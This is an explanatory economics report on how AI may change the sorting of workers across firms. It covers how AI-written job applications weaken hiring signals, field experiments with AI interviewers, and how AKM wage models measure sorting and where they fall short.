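At first, only the less able worker uses the tool, which slightly narrows the gap between the two workers. Once the tool is better than both workers at its task, both use it, and the difference in their other skill matters more. If firm quality multiplies output, the gain from sorting also falls at first and then rises.

Benzell and Myers find that mathematical and verbal test scores have a correlation of 0.61 among 1,618 Americans, and are positively correlated in every industry and occupation they examine. Other studies they review find that people with strong social skills tend to have weaker manual skills. Of the ten recent studies of generative AI at work that they count, seven found that it narrowed the gap between workers and three found that it widened it. They suggest that narrowing is common because current AI is better than the weakest workers but not the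 strongest, and because workers who are strong in one skill the affected jobs use tend to be strong in the others. If they are right, some of those gaps should widen again as AI overtakes the strongest workers at particular tasks.

Sorting complicates this forecast. If firms hire people of equal overall ability, as in Kremer's model, and the work consists of two tasks, a worker who is better than a colleague at one task must be worse at the other. Benzell and Myers show that the two skills are then negatively correlated within each firm, even if they are positively correlated in the population. AI that does one of the tasks would help some colleagues much more than others. Colleagues who were well matched would no longer be, and some would have reason to move. The result assumes perfect sorting on overall ability, so the negative correlation should be weaker in real firms.

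*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole teams. In its example, six coders each have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers have the opposite skills. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, which is low if either is low. Each person alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5.

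| Workforce | Output per person | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Six coders in one firm | 5.0 | 1.49 |
| Six coders and six writers in two mixed firms | 13.8 | 4.13 |

The way the twelve people sort nearly triples output per person, even though a single scale of ability would rate them all equal and leave no differences to sort by. An AI agent with a skill of 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any one of them but less competent than a mixed team. Imas and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why organizations of people can outperform an AI that beats the average person.

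They also add two coordinators, who are weak at both coding and writing but help others work together. A test of individual performance would rank the coordinators last. Yet each earns 2.41, well above what a coder earns in a firm of coders, because a coordinator makes a firm's six specialists more productive and raises the firm's best size from six people to seven. A researcher who relied on the test would find the lowest scorers in highly productive firms and might mistake this for negative sorting.

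In this model, firms can copy AI agents, unlike people, any number of times at a cost of 1 each. An agent with the same profile as a writer would be much cheaper than a human writer, who earns 4.13, so firms would have reason to replace writers with copies. They would still need someone who could code. Two workers who were equally valuable before AI would then have very different prospects at the best firms, because of how their strengths compare with the AI's.

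Coordination might be the most valuable strength. Imas and colleagues argue that AI is still poor at it, and that this helps explain steady or rising demand for experienced managers. If AI agents became good enough at working together, output per agent would keep rising with firm size, and large firms made up mostly of AI could displace those that rely on people. They present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts.

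### When workers become more alike and firms less so

AI may reduce the differences between workers while increasing the differences between firms. Autor's slides include an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang with 453 professionals. Without ChatGPT, a person who scored one grade higher on a first writing task scored about 0.41 higher on a second. With ChatGPT, that person scored only 0.14 higher. Autor points out that, in an assignment model, such levelling lowers the scarcity value of the best workers because others become closer substitutes for them.

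This does not settle what happens to sorting. When output is ability times firm quality, the gain from sorting is the difference in ability multiplied by the difference in firm quality:

| Abilities of the two workers | Qualities of the two firms | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 1.5 |

AI that raises the less able worker from 1 to 1.5 halves the gain from sorting if the firms stay the same. If AI also makes the better firm's data, software or customer base more productive, and this raises the firm's quality to 3, the gain returns to 1. Any further rise makes sorting more valuable than it was before AI. An experiment that gives the same tool to workers on the same task cannot detect this effect, because it holds the firm constant.

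More generally, a technology strengthens the case for sorting if it raises the value of extra ability by more units of output at the best firms than at the others. The models suggest where to look for the difference:

| What the technology changes | Sorting tends to weaken if | Sorting tends to strengthen if |
|---|---|---|
| Who does some of the tasks in a job | The machine adds more to a less able worker's output | The machine adds more to an abler worker's output |
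| How specialized workers are | People can do each other's tasks reasonably well | The remaining work requires narrower expertise |
| Where workers get help | Free advice makes everyone who uses it equally productive | Solving the hardest problems still depends on a person's knowledge |
| How much workers and firms differ | Differences in ability shrink proportionally more than differences between firms grow | Differences between firms grow proportionally more than differences in ability shrink |

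The first row assumes that all firms adopt the machine. If only the best firms adopt it, the machine can strengthen or weaken sorting more, as in the two-task example, because no change at the other firms offsets its effect.

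## What happens to sorting if AI makes ability harder to see?

Generative AI lets almost anyone write a polished cover letter in seconds, so employers may lose one of the signals they use to judge applicants. Sorting would then weaken even if better firms wanted able workers as much as ever, and the economy would lose output that better information could recover.

### How a costly letter can reveal ability

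The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why employers can learn from a signal that has no value in itself. Sending the signal must take less money or effort for able people than for others, so that only able people find it worthwhile.

In the multiplicative example with two workers and two firms, suppose the job at the better firm pays 1.5 more, and the firm offers it to whoever sends a carefully tailored letter. The time and effort of writing one are equivalent to losing 0.4 in pay for the abler worker and 1.6 for the less able worker. Only the abler worker will write one, so the firm can identify that worker even if it reads only the first paragraph.

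Signalling can use up most of the gain from sorting people. The letter raises expected output from 4.5 to 5 but uses up 0.4, leaving a net benefit of 0.1.

If AI reduces the cost of the letter to 0.05 for both workers, both will send one. The better firm will again have to guess which worker is more able, and expected output will return to 4.5. If the firm keeps requiring letters, the workers will also spend a total of 0.1 on letters that don't help it choose.

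The signal fails when able and less able workers can send it with the same effort, or when employers have nothing harder to ask for. If AI only cut both workers' effort to a tenth, the firm could ask for something ten times as demanding and separate them as before. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) shows formally that without a difference in effort, able and less able applicants all send the same signal, which economists call pooling. The paper recommends tests that depend more on creative work and less on routine tasks that AI can do. It also points out that AI may help people learn faster, so pooling would be permanent only if AI's capability grew faster than its effect on human learning.

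Uneven use of AI can make ability harder to see well before everyone has it. Suppose able applicants write letters that score 8 and others write letters that score 4. If AI adds 4 points to every letter, the scores become 12 and 8, and employers can still tell the groups apart. But if only half of each group uses AI, a letter that scores 8 may come from an able applicant without AI or a less able one with it. If the groups are the same size, half of all letters score 8, and each of these is equally likely to come from either group.

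### What changed on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a platform where employers hire people around the world for short digital tasks. Workers apply with a written proposal and a bid, the price they ask for the job. The data cover about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Over 99.9% of the applications came from people who had never worked for that employer, so employers had little besides the proposal and bid to judge them by.

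Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concern the particular job, such as whether the applicant has read the details and understands the goal, and four cover general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria count double, but a proposal gets no credit for them if the worker copied almost all of it from another of their own proposals. Scores run from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

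The platform also recorded how long applicants took between opening a job post and applying, which serves as the measure of effort. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants took only about a minute and a half on average. Even so, when the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal tended to score higher. Workers who put in more effort were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

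Employers seem to have understood this. Before ChatGPT, raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the equivalent was about $15. Other changes point the same way:

| | Before ChatGPT | Later applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the platform's AI writing tool |
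| Increase in the chance of being hired from 3 extra points | 30–40% | About 10% |
| Effect of more effort on the score | Higher score | Higher score without the platform's tool, lower score with it |
| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, but the variation no longer helped employers predict who would do good work. Effort still predicted five-star jobs almost as strongly as it had before. This suggests that workers still differed in ways that mattered to employers, but that employers had lost their means of spotting the difference.

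These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI may also have changed the jobs employers posted and how productive workers were. The average number of applications per job also more than doubled, from 29 to 63.

### A simulated market without the signal

To isolate the effect, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the written signal. Each worker has an ability a and a cost c, the lowest payment they would accept for the job. Workers choose a bid b and a level of effort e. The proposal's score depends on effort and some luck, and effort is easier for abler workers. Employers see the bid, the score and the worker's record, but not ability or effort.

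Nobody observes ability in the data either, so Galdin and Silbert infer it from workers' choices. A worker should keep improving a proposal until

(b − c) · (increase in the chance of being hired from a little more effort) = cost of that effort.

The data show how bids and effort affect the chance of being hired. A similar condition for the best bid gives c. If one worker puts in more effort than another with the same amount to gain, effort must be easier for the first worker, who is therefore rated as more able in the model.

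On this measure, employers would pay about $52 for one standard deviation more ability. They would value a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. A worker's country, reputation and speed in finding the job explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, while the correlation between ability and the tailoring score is 0.55. Without the information in proposals, employers would therefore have very little evidence of a worker's ability.

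In the simulation without a written signal, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers who need more pay to take a job fare worse than cheaper ones of the same high ability:

| Simulated change in hiring | All workers in the group | Fifth with the lowest costs | Fifth with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% | −15% | −24% |
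| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% | +14% | +39% |

The 39% rise starts from a low level because employers rarely hire workers who are both expensive and less able. Without the signal, employers give more weight to price, which makes it harder for abler workers to compete because their costs tend to be slightly higher (the correlation is 0.19). If abler workers had lower costs, price competition would have made up for much of the lost information.

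The effect on welfare is small by comparison. Average wages fall by 5%, and workers' total gains fall by 4%. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages more than offset the loss of ability. Total surplus falls by 1%. Workers no longer spend time on proposals, which recovers part of the loss, much as dropping the letter saves 0.4 in the example with two firms.

All these figures come from a simulation in which written proposals contain no information. In the actual market, employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. The results also depend on treating willingness to make an effort as a sign of ability. The model leaves out the value of building a reputation, which Galdin and Silbert think is why it implies that more than a quarter of workers would pay to be hired.

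The model's main limitation for studying sorting across firms is that all employers are alike before they see their applicants. So the simulation can show who gets hired, but not which firms hire them. Its 1% loss also leaves out any output lost when an able worker ends up at a worse firm.

### How employers reacted to an AI writing tool

On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used its launch to study what employers did. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. The paper measures how closely a proposal is tailored to a job by how much its keywords overlap with those in the job post.

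Workers with access to the tool sent letters that were 0.16 standard deviations more tailored than those of workers without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations. People who had previously written generic letters improved most, so the tool narrowed the differences that had made letters informative.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer to an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. For callbacks, the link fell by 70% among AI-assisted letters and by 36% among letters written without the tool, so capable applicants who still wrote every word themselves also got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly than newcomers, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

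Employers turned to workers' past reviews instead. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes those reviews, grew 22% stronger, though the link between the score and offers hardly changed. This shift favours established workers over able newcomers. On Upwork, by contrast, credentials and reputation mattered less after ChatGPT's release.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool's launch, so their data do not show the fall in wages that Galdin and Silbert simulated. The two results are compatible, because the tool wrote only 17% of applications and the data end five months after the launch.

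### When AI makes applications more informative

AI can also remove differences between applications that have nothing to do with ability. If an excellent programmer writes poor English, better writing software may give employers a more accurate impression of their skill. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models both possibilities. Whether employers make more mistakes depends on how much AI improves experts' applications compared with non-experts'.

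*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4–9% less accurate at screening. However, accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. Cui and colleagues point out that the evaluators knew whether applicants had used AI. Most real employers do not, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

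Losses of this size would have a modest effect in the example with two firms. A 9% drop in accuracy, from 75% to about 68%, lowers expected output from 4.75 to 4.68, which is still some way above the output from random matching.

An older kind of writing aid, software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in résumés, seems to have done no harm. When Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton tested it, more job seekers found work with it, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, attribute the result to clearer résumés.

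### Falling back on experience

An employer who trusts letters less has to put more weight on other information, even if that information has not improved. In the standard formula for combining noisy signals, each signal's weight is its precision divided by the total precision of everything the employer knows, including the average for all applicants. When letters become less precise, that total falls, so the other weights rise.

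Suppose this average and an applicant's work record each have a precision of 1, and the cover letter has a precision of 2. The letter then gets a weight of 50% and the record 25%. If AI makes the letter uninformative, the weight on the record doubles to 50%, although the record is no more reliable.

This can change who gets the job. Suppose that, on a scale where the average applicant's ability is 0, a talented newcomer has an ability of 2 but only an average record, while a more experienced rival has an ability of 1 and a record that reflects it. If their letters reflect their true abilities, the employer estimates the newcomer's ability at 1 and the rival's at 0.75, and hires the newcomer. Without the letters, the employer estimates their abilities at 0 and 0.5, and hires the rival.

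In Qian and Yu's summary of the model in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026), a firm uses experience and noisy application materials to decide which applicants are worth a costly evaluation. As AI makes the materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good matches. A fairly cheap assessment before the full evaluation can give them another chance.

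Qian and Yu use their own model to study how much employers could learn from application materials under the best possible rule for using them. Applicants differ in qualifications the employer can see and in productive qualities it can't. They also differ in how easily they can make an application look better than it should, a skill that is useless in the job. As this skill varies more widely among people with similar qualifications, a strong application increasingly reflects the skill rather than the hidden qualities. Qian and Yu prove that hiring on qualifications alone then becomes as good as any other rule, even after counting what applicants put into their applications.

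The loss depends on how much the hidden qualities matter. In one of their examples, qualifications and hidden quality both range evenly from 0 to 1, hidden quality counts four times as much, and the employer hires half of all applicants. The average hire is worth 2.5 if the employer chooses at random, 2.75 if it chooses by qualifications, and about 3.52 if it can see both. Hiring on qualifications alone therefore achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain over random hiring.

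Qian and Yu propose a two-track compromise. Applicants with strong qualifications get the job without submitting anything more, and some of the others can qualify by meeting a demanding written requirement. This spares many people the writing and still gives a chance to able applicants whose qualifications don't show their ability. An employer may have little reason to drop a useless requirement on its own initiative, because the applicants do the work. In an extreme case, the effort of applying nearly cancels out the value of the jobs to applicants, and the employer hires exactly the people it would have hired without the requirement.

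The proof assumes that, among people with the same qualifications, skill at improving applications is unrelated to hidden quality. That seems reasonable for surgeons. But in a job that involves working with AI all day, using it well in an application may show a relevant ability, so the application would keep some of its value.

### Interviews and tests that reveal ability

AI may also make ability easier to see, by letting firms interview far more people than their recruiters could. In one field experiment, some applicants had a structured video interview with an AI system, while others went through ordinary résumé screening. Of those who passed the AI interview, 54% passed the final interview with a human, compared with 34% from the résumé track. The 20-percentage-point difference is imprecise, with a standard error of 12 points.

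Five months later, 23% of the top applicants from the AI track had found new jobs, compared with 18% from the other track. The AI system tended to choose younger people with less experience and fewer advanced credentials. If those choices were sound, AI interviews could help able newcomers whom employers overlook when they rely on experience.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment at a firm that received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned the eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying through the first months.

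Better retention is stronger evidence than more offers that recruiters had become better at recognizing ability. Recruiters also gave AI-interviewed applicants higher scores, so the extra offers could reflect leniency, but a firm that had merely become more lenient would probably have lost more of its new workers. Jabarian and Henkel also found that recruiters gave standardized tests more weight after an AI interview, so they may not have trusted the interview itself the most.

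Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same three-way design, in which one group could choose their interviewer. It considers what happens when firms take that choice into account. If abler or more confident people prefer one kind of interviewer, firms can also learn about applicants from their choice, and applicants may start choosing with that in mind.

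Employers could also ask applicants for a small payment in place of the effort that writing used to take. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes field experiments on large online labour markets in which workers could pay a little to show that they were interested or available. This helped applicants and employers find each other, and the matches lasted. But everyone pays the same fee, so it reveals ability only if able applicants gain more from being noticed. Otherwise it mainly identifies people who are keen or can easily afford it.

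A better test helps only if employers act on the result. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models recruiters who can test whether applicants understand their field. If a long list of papers is enough to get hired, recruiters hire productive applicants even if they fail the test. Applicants must also believe that the test is accurate, or they will not study for it.

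The effect of better tests on sorting also depends on which firms use them. Each experiment above concerns a single employer or platform. With complementarity, the better firm has more reason to pay for a test. If AI made testing cheap enough for both firms, the better firm could still outbid the other for a worker they both identified as able.

### Hidden ability or lost complementarity?

The remedy for able workers being scattered across good and bad firms depends on why they are scattered. Suppose that AI instead raises the less able worker's output at the better firm from 2 to 3, while the abler worker still produces 4 there. The abler worker then produces 1 more than the less able worker at either firm.

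| | Ability is hidden | Ability is worth the same at both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output from the abler worker at the better firm | 2 | 1 |
| Extra output from the abler worker at the other firm | 1 | 1 |
| Expected total output, random matching | 4.5 | 5 |
| Total output, matching by rank | 5 | 5 |
| Extra output from a free and perfect test | 0.5 | 0 |

Demand for tests alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. If both workers cost the same to hire, either firm would pay to find out which is abler, even if ability is worth the same at both firms. In that case, one firm's gain would be the other's loss, and the money spent on testing would be wasted. If better firms were willing to pay more for the same information, that would be a clearer sign of complementarity.

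Sorting after hiring can also help show whether ability is merely hidden or is worth no more at better firms. If it is merely hidden, sorting should be weak among new entrants to the labour market and stronger among people with longer careers, whose employers have had time to learn about them. If ability is worth no more at better firms, learning about it gives nobody a reason to move. Most of the evidence on AI-written applications comes from freelance jobs that last a few hours or days, which are too short to show which of these patterns will appear in ordinary employment.

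## How do economists measure sorting between workers and firms?

Most researchers infer ability and firm quality from pay. The standard method is the AKM model, which John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis published in 1999. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, write its wage equation as

log wage of worker i at firm j in year t = α_i + ψ_j + X_it·β + U_it.

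The worker effect, α_i, is the part of log pay that follows a worker across employers. The firm effect, ψ_j, is the part that firm j pays to all its workers. X_it stands for things researchers can observe, such as experience, and β measures how much these affect pay. U_it is chance variation.

### Separating worker effects from firm effects

A worker may earn a lot because of their own skills or because the firm pays everyone well. People who change firms make it possible to tell the two apart. Suppose two workers swap employers and have the following log wages:

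| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 3.00 at firm 1 | 3.25 at firm 2 |
| Worker B | 3.50 at firm 2 | 3.35 at firm 1 |

Worker A gains 0.25 and worker B loses 0.15. If both also receive the same general pay rise, that rise must be 0.05 and firm 2 must pay 0.20 more than firm 1. In the first year, B earned 0.50 more than A. The difference in pay between the firms accounts for 0.20 of this gap, so B's worker effect is 0.30 higher than A's.

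Few pairs of firms exchange workers directly. If nobody moves between firms 1 and 2 but each exchanges workers with firm 3, researchers can still compare them by comparing each with firm 3. Firms without such links drop out of the analysis. In *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026) trace these links in records of about 660,000 workers in the Italian region of Veneto. For a typical pair of firms, direct moves contribute almost nothing to the estimated difference in firm effects. The estimate relies on chains that average more than 13 moves, and about 90% of the weight falls on chains that pass through other industries.

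### Turning the effects into a measure of sorting

Leaving aside the observed characteristics, the variance of log wages has four parts:

Var(log wage) = Var(α) + Var(ψ) + 2·Cov(α, ψ) + Var(U).

The third part, twice the covariance of worker and firm effects, is the contribution of sorting. It is positive if high-wage workers tend to work at high-wage firms.

Suppose half of all workers have a worker effect of 0.4 and the rest 0, half of all jobs are at firms with a firm effect of 0.2 and the rest at firms with 0, and there is no chance variation. The variance then depends on how many workers are at a firm of their own rank:

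| Workers at a firm of their own rank | Correlation of worker and firm effects | Worker variance | Firm variance | Twice the covariance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

For the US in 2007–2013, *Firming Up Inequality* attributes 59% of the variance of log earnings to workers, 10% to firms and 13% to sorting. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.27 between the worker and firm components of earnings.

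### Two assumptions that conflict with sorting models

The AKM model assumes that log pay is additive, so moving from one firm to another changes every worker's pay by the same percentage. Complementarity between workers and firms can be consistent with this assumption. For example, if output equaled ability times firm quality and every worker earned a fixed share of it, log pay would be exactly additive.

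The conflict arises because able workers compete for places at good firms. In Eeckhout and Kircher's search model, a good firm that hires a less able worker gives up the chance to hire an abler one, and it pays less to make up for that. With output xy, where x is ability and y is firm quality, a worker who accepts the first firm they meet earns x²/2 − (x − y)²/4. Pay is therefore highest at the firm that suits the worker, not at the best firm:

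| | Pay at a firm of quality 0.5 | Pay at a firm of quality 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker of ability 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| Worker of ability 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.245 |

Moving to the better firm lowers one worker's wage by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.01. A single firm effect cannot describe both changes, and their average is zero. Eeckhout and Kircher prove that if ability and firm quality are both spread evenly, firm effects do not vary with firm quality except near the ends of the range. The AKM correlation would then be about zero even in a market with positive sorting.

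The other assumption, exogenous mobility, is that chance variation in pay is unrelated to which firms a worker joins. Under this assumption, workers can move to firms that pay everyone more, but they don't leave because of a personal pay cut or join because of an unusually good personal offer. In many search models, however, workers move because of such offers.

The economists David Card, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline checked both assumptions in Germany by following workers' pay before and after they changed firms. They concluded that additivity was a good approximation and found no drop in pay before people left. Bonhomme and colleagues also describe their earlier work on Sweden, where they found evidence against both assumptions, although an additive model came close to explaining the variance of log wages.

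Huang and colleagues argue that the usual check is too weak because it compares groups of firms, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and because it only compares moves in one direction with moves back. They also check longer loops of moves. For example, if moving from firm 1 to firm 2 raises log pay by 0.1, and moving from firm 2 to firm 3 raises it by another 0.1, then moving directly from firm 1 to firm 3 should raise it by 0.2. They reject this consistency in the Veneto data (p = 0.007). An additive model may still summarize overall pay differences fairly well, but the gap between two firm effects is a poor guide to what a worker would gain by moving between them.

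### Why too few moves hide sorting

Even if both assumptions hold, AKM estimates tend to understate sorting when few workers change firms, a problem called limited mobility bias. Suppose a firm's estimated effect is 0.1 too high because its few movers happened to do well. The regression splits each wage into a worker effect and a firm effect, so it estimates the worker effects of the firm's other workers about 0.1 too low. These errors make firms look more different than they are and push the estimated worker and firm effects in opposite directions.

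In the example with 75% of workers at a firm of their own rank, the true correlation is 0.5. If errors in the firm effects pass fully into the worker effects, the estimated correlation is 0.19 when the errors have a variance of 0.005, and zero when the variance is 0.01. Adding more firms with few movers would not help, because each firm effect would be as noisy as before.

Bonhomme and colleagues reproduce a German experiment that shows the bias. When the sample includes only a tenth of the workers, the estimated correlation is low or negative. The estimate rises as the researchers add the other workers back, although the labour market is the same throughout.

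One type of correction estimates how much of the variance and covariance comes from error and subtracts it. The earliest version assumed that chance variation in pay was equally large for everyone. The leave-out method of Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten drops that assumption. It predicts each wage observation from a regression that leaves that observation out, so the chance part of a wage doesn't affect its own prediction. It then uses the prediction errors to work out how noisy the estimates are.

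Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa instead group firms into a small number of classes with similar wage distributions and estimate effects for each class. Many workers move between classes even if few move between any two firms. The method can also relax additivity by letting a class of firms pay some types of workers relatively more than others, but it ignores differences between firms in the same class.

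Corrections can change the sign of the sorting estimate. In a comparison of five countries, uncorrected AKM estimates put sorting's share of wage variance below zero in three of them. After correction, the share was positive in all five, ranging from 4% to 13%, while the share due to firm effects fell from 12–24% to 5–17%.

### Strong sorting in Austria

Borovičková and Shimer (2019), in *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms*, estimate the correlation between worker and firm types without estimating any individual type. They define a worker's type as the average log wage the worker can expect across jobs, and a firm's type as the average log wage it can expect to pay. Their data cover Austrian workers over 36 years, but the median man has only two employers in that time and the median firm has only three male employees, which leaves few observations for estimating each type.

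To estimate the covariance between workers' and firms' average log wages, economists need at least two independent wages for each worker and each firm. For each job, they multiply the worker's average log wage in other jobs by the firm's average log wage for its other employees. Both averages exclude the wage in the job itself, so an unusually high wage there cannot raise both. They then average these products across all jobs to get the covariance.

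A worker's successive wages may not be independent, because people often use one job to get a better one. Borovičková and Shimer therefore use only one job from each period of employment in their preferred version, where a spell of registered unemployment separates the periods. The correlation is then 0.44 for men and 0.42 for women, and other versions range from about 0.4 to 0.6. On nearly the same data, the uncorrected AKM correlation never exceeds 0.07.

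Borovičková and Shimer attribute the gap mainly to limited mobility bias. A simple model of the bias explains about half of the gap. Another reason may be that the same people often work together at several firms, so their moves provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated moves would.

One drawback is that a firm's type depends on whom it employs as well as on how well it pays a given worker. Suppose two equally good firms both set log pay equal to ability, and one always employs workers of ability 3 and 4 while the other always employs workers of ability 1 and 2. The firms' types are then 3.5 and 1.5, and the correlation between worker and firm types is 0.89. The method counts this coworker sorting as sorting into better firms. AKM would find no difference between the two firms if it had enough movers to compare them.

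In the Austrian data, the correlation for men rises with age, from about 0.4 for those under 25 to above 0.6 for those in their thirties and close to 0.8 for those over 45. Borovičková and Shimer consider this consistent with employers gradually learning about workers' ability. The pattern for women is less clear, perhaps because many leave work and return while raising children.

### Can wages show whether sorting is positive or negative?

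The methods described so far treat high-paying firms as the better ones. Eeckhout and Kircher object that this may be wrong, because positive and negative sorting can produce identical wages. They compare two markets without search costs, in which ability x and firm quality y are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Output is xy + y in the first and x(1 − y) + y in the second. The ablest workers work at the best firms in the first market and at the worst firms in the second, but a worker of ability x earns x²/2 in both.

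| | Worker of ability 0.2 | Worker of ability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage in either market | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Employer's quality under positive sorting | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Employer's profit under positive sorting | 0.22 | 1.12 |
| Employer's quality under negative sorting | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Employer's profit under negative sorting | 0.82 | 0.52 |

In both markets, the more able worker is at the firm that pays more. In the second market, this is the worse firm, but economists could tell that only from the profits. Seeing occasional mismatches would not help, since Eeckhout and Kircher show that mismatched workers' wages can also be the same in both markets.

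Economists can still use wages to measure how strong complementarity is, whatever its sign. In the search model with output a·xy, the gap between a worker's highest and lowest pay equals the search cost, c. The worker accepts firms up to K = 2√(c/a) away from the ideal one, so a = 4c/K². With a pay gap of 0.01, a is 1 if workers accept firms up to 0.2 away and 0.25 if they accept firms up to 0.4 away.

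The most direct reply to the objection is to rank firms by profit. Bartolucci, Devicienti and Monzón do this for firms in Veneto in *Identifying Sorting in Practice*, and rank workers by their wages. They find positive sorting, with a correlation of about 0.52. An earlier draft by Bartolucci and Devicienti (2011) explains how workers' moves between firms can be used to detect sorting. Without sorting, the quality of the firm a worker moves to should not depend on the worker's ability, while with positive sorting, abler workers should be more likely to move to better firms. One limitation is that profit figures usually cover a whole firm, while the theory concerns the profit from each job.

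*Identifying Equilibrium Models of Labor Market Sorting* (Hagedorn, Law and Manovskii, 2017) proves that, even without data on profits, wages and workers' moves between jobs are enough to identify both the sign and the strength of sorting in a version of Becker's model where searching takes time. In Eeckhout and Kircher's model, searching has a fixed cost instead. Eeckhout and Kircher accept that time-consuming search leaves some room to identify the sign, but they point out that this room shrinks as the loss from waiting between offers falls. Hagedorn, Law and Manovskii's result also depends on the model being right about how workers and firms bargain.

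### High-wage firms and productive firms

In *Firm Productivity, Wages, and Sorting*, Lochner and Schulz (2021) measure firm quality in Germany by productivity instead of pay. They combine wage records with a survey of establishments and estimate each establishment's productivity as the part of its output that its inputs, including the ability of its workforce, do not explain. They still use wages to rank workers by ability.

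The correlation between workers' ability ranks and firms' productivity ranks is only 0.07. Many unproductive firms pay quite well. Almost every type of worker earns less at the most productive firms than at somewhat less productive ones, which contradicts the AKM assumption that a better firm pays everyone more. Able workers tend to move to higher-paying jobs, even at less productive firms.

The correlation may be low because productive firms offer better working conditions or have more power to hold wages down, or because young firms have to pay well to grow. Errors in measured productivity would also pull it towards zero, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.07.

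The estimates that Lochner and Schulz collect for Germany and Denmark differ as much between methods as between countries:

| Data | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | AKM | 0.21 |
| Germany | Structural model using wages and moves | 0.76 |
| Germany | Firms ranked by productivity | 0.07 |
| Denmark | AKM | 0.05 |
| Denmark | Firms grouped into classes | 0.28 |
| Denmark | Structural model with search on the job | 0.39 |

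These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different samples and years and do not all measure the same thing. The productivity figure comes closest to measuring whether abler workers work at better firms. AKM measures sorting into firms that pay a given worker more, which is what matters for wage inequality.

### Measuring ability directly

Some researchers measure ability with test scores, such as those from Swedish military conscription, instead of inferring it from pay. A score from before someone's first job can't reflect their employer's pay policy or the training they later receive. But a test captures only part of what makes someone productive, so sorting looks weaker than it is. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, and the rest of the score is unrelated to where people work, a true correlation of 0.44 between ability and firm quality will be measured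 as 0.22. Researchers also need a separate measure of firm quality, because scores alone can show only whether people of similar ability work together.

Data on education and occupation are available for many more people. *TWICE* (Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) groups Portuguese workers by education, occupation, age and tenure, and firms by characteristics such as size, productivity and sector. Sorting between these groups accounts for 11.6% of wage variance, compared with 7.2% in an AKM model of the same data. Another 7.3% comes from particular types of workers earning more or less at particular types of firms than an additive model would predict. The method avoids limited mobility bias, but it misses differences in ability between workers with the same recorded characteristics.

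### What would these methods register if technology weakened sorting?

The share of wage variance due to sorting can be misleading, because it changes when pay changes, even if nobody moves. The earlier example, with 75% of workers at a firm of their own rank, shows the problem:

| Change | Correlation | Twice the covariance | Sorting's share of wage variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.020 | 29% |
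| Pay gap between workers halves | 0.50 | 0.010 | 33% |
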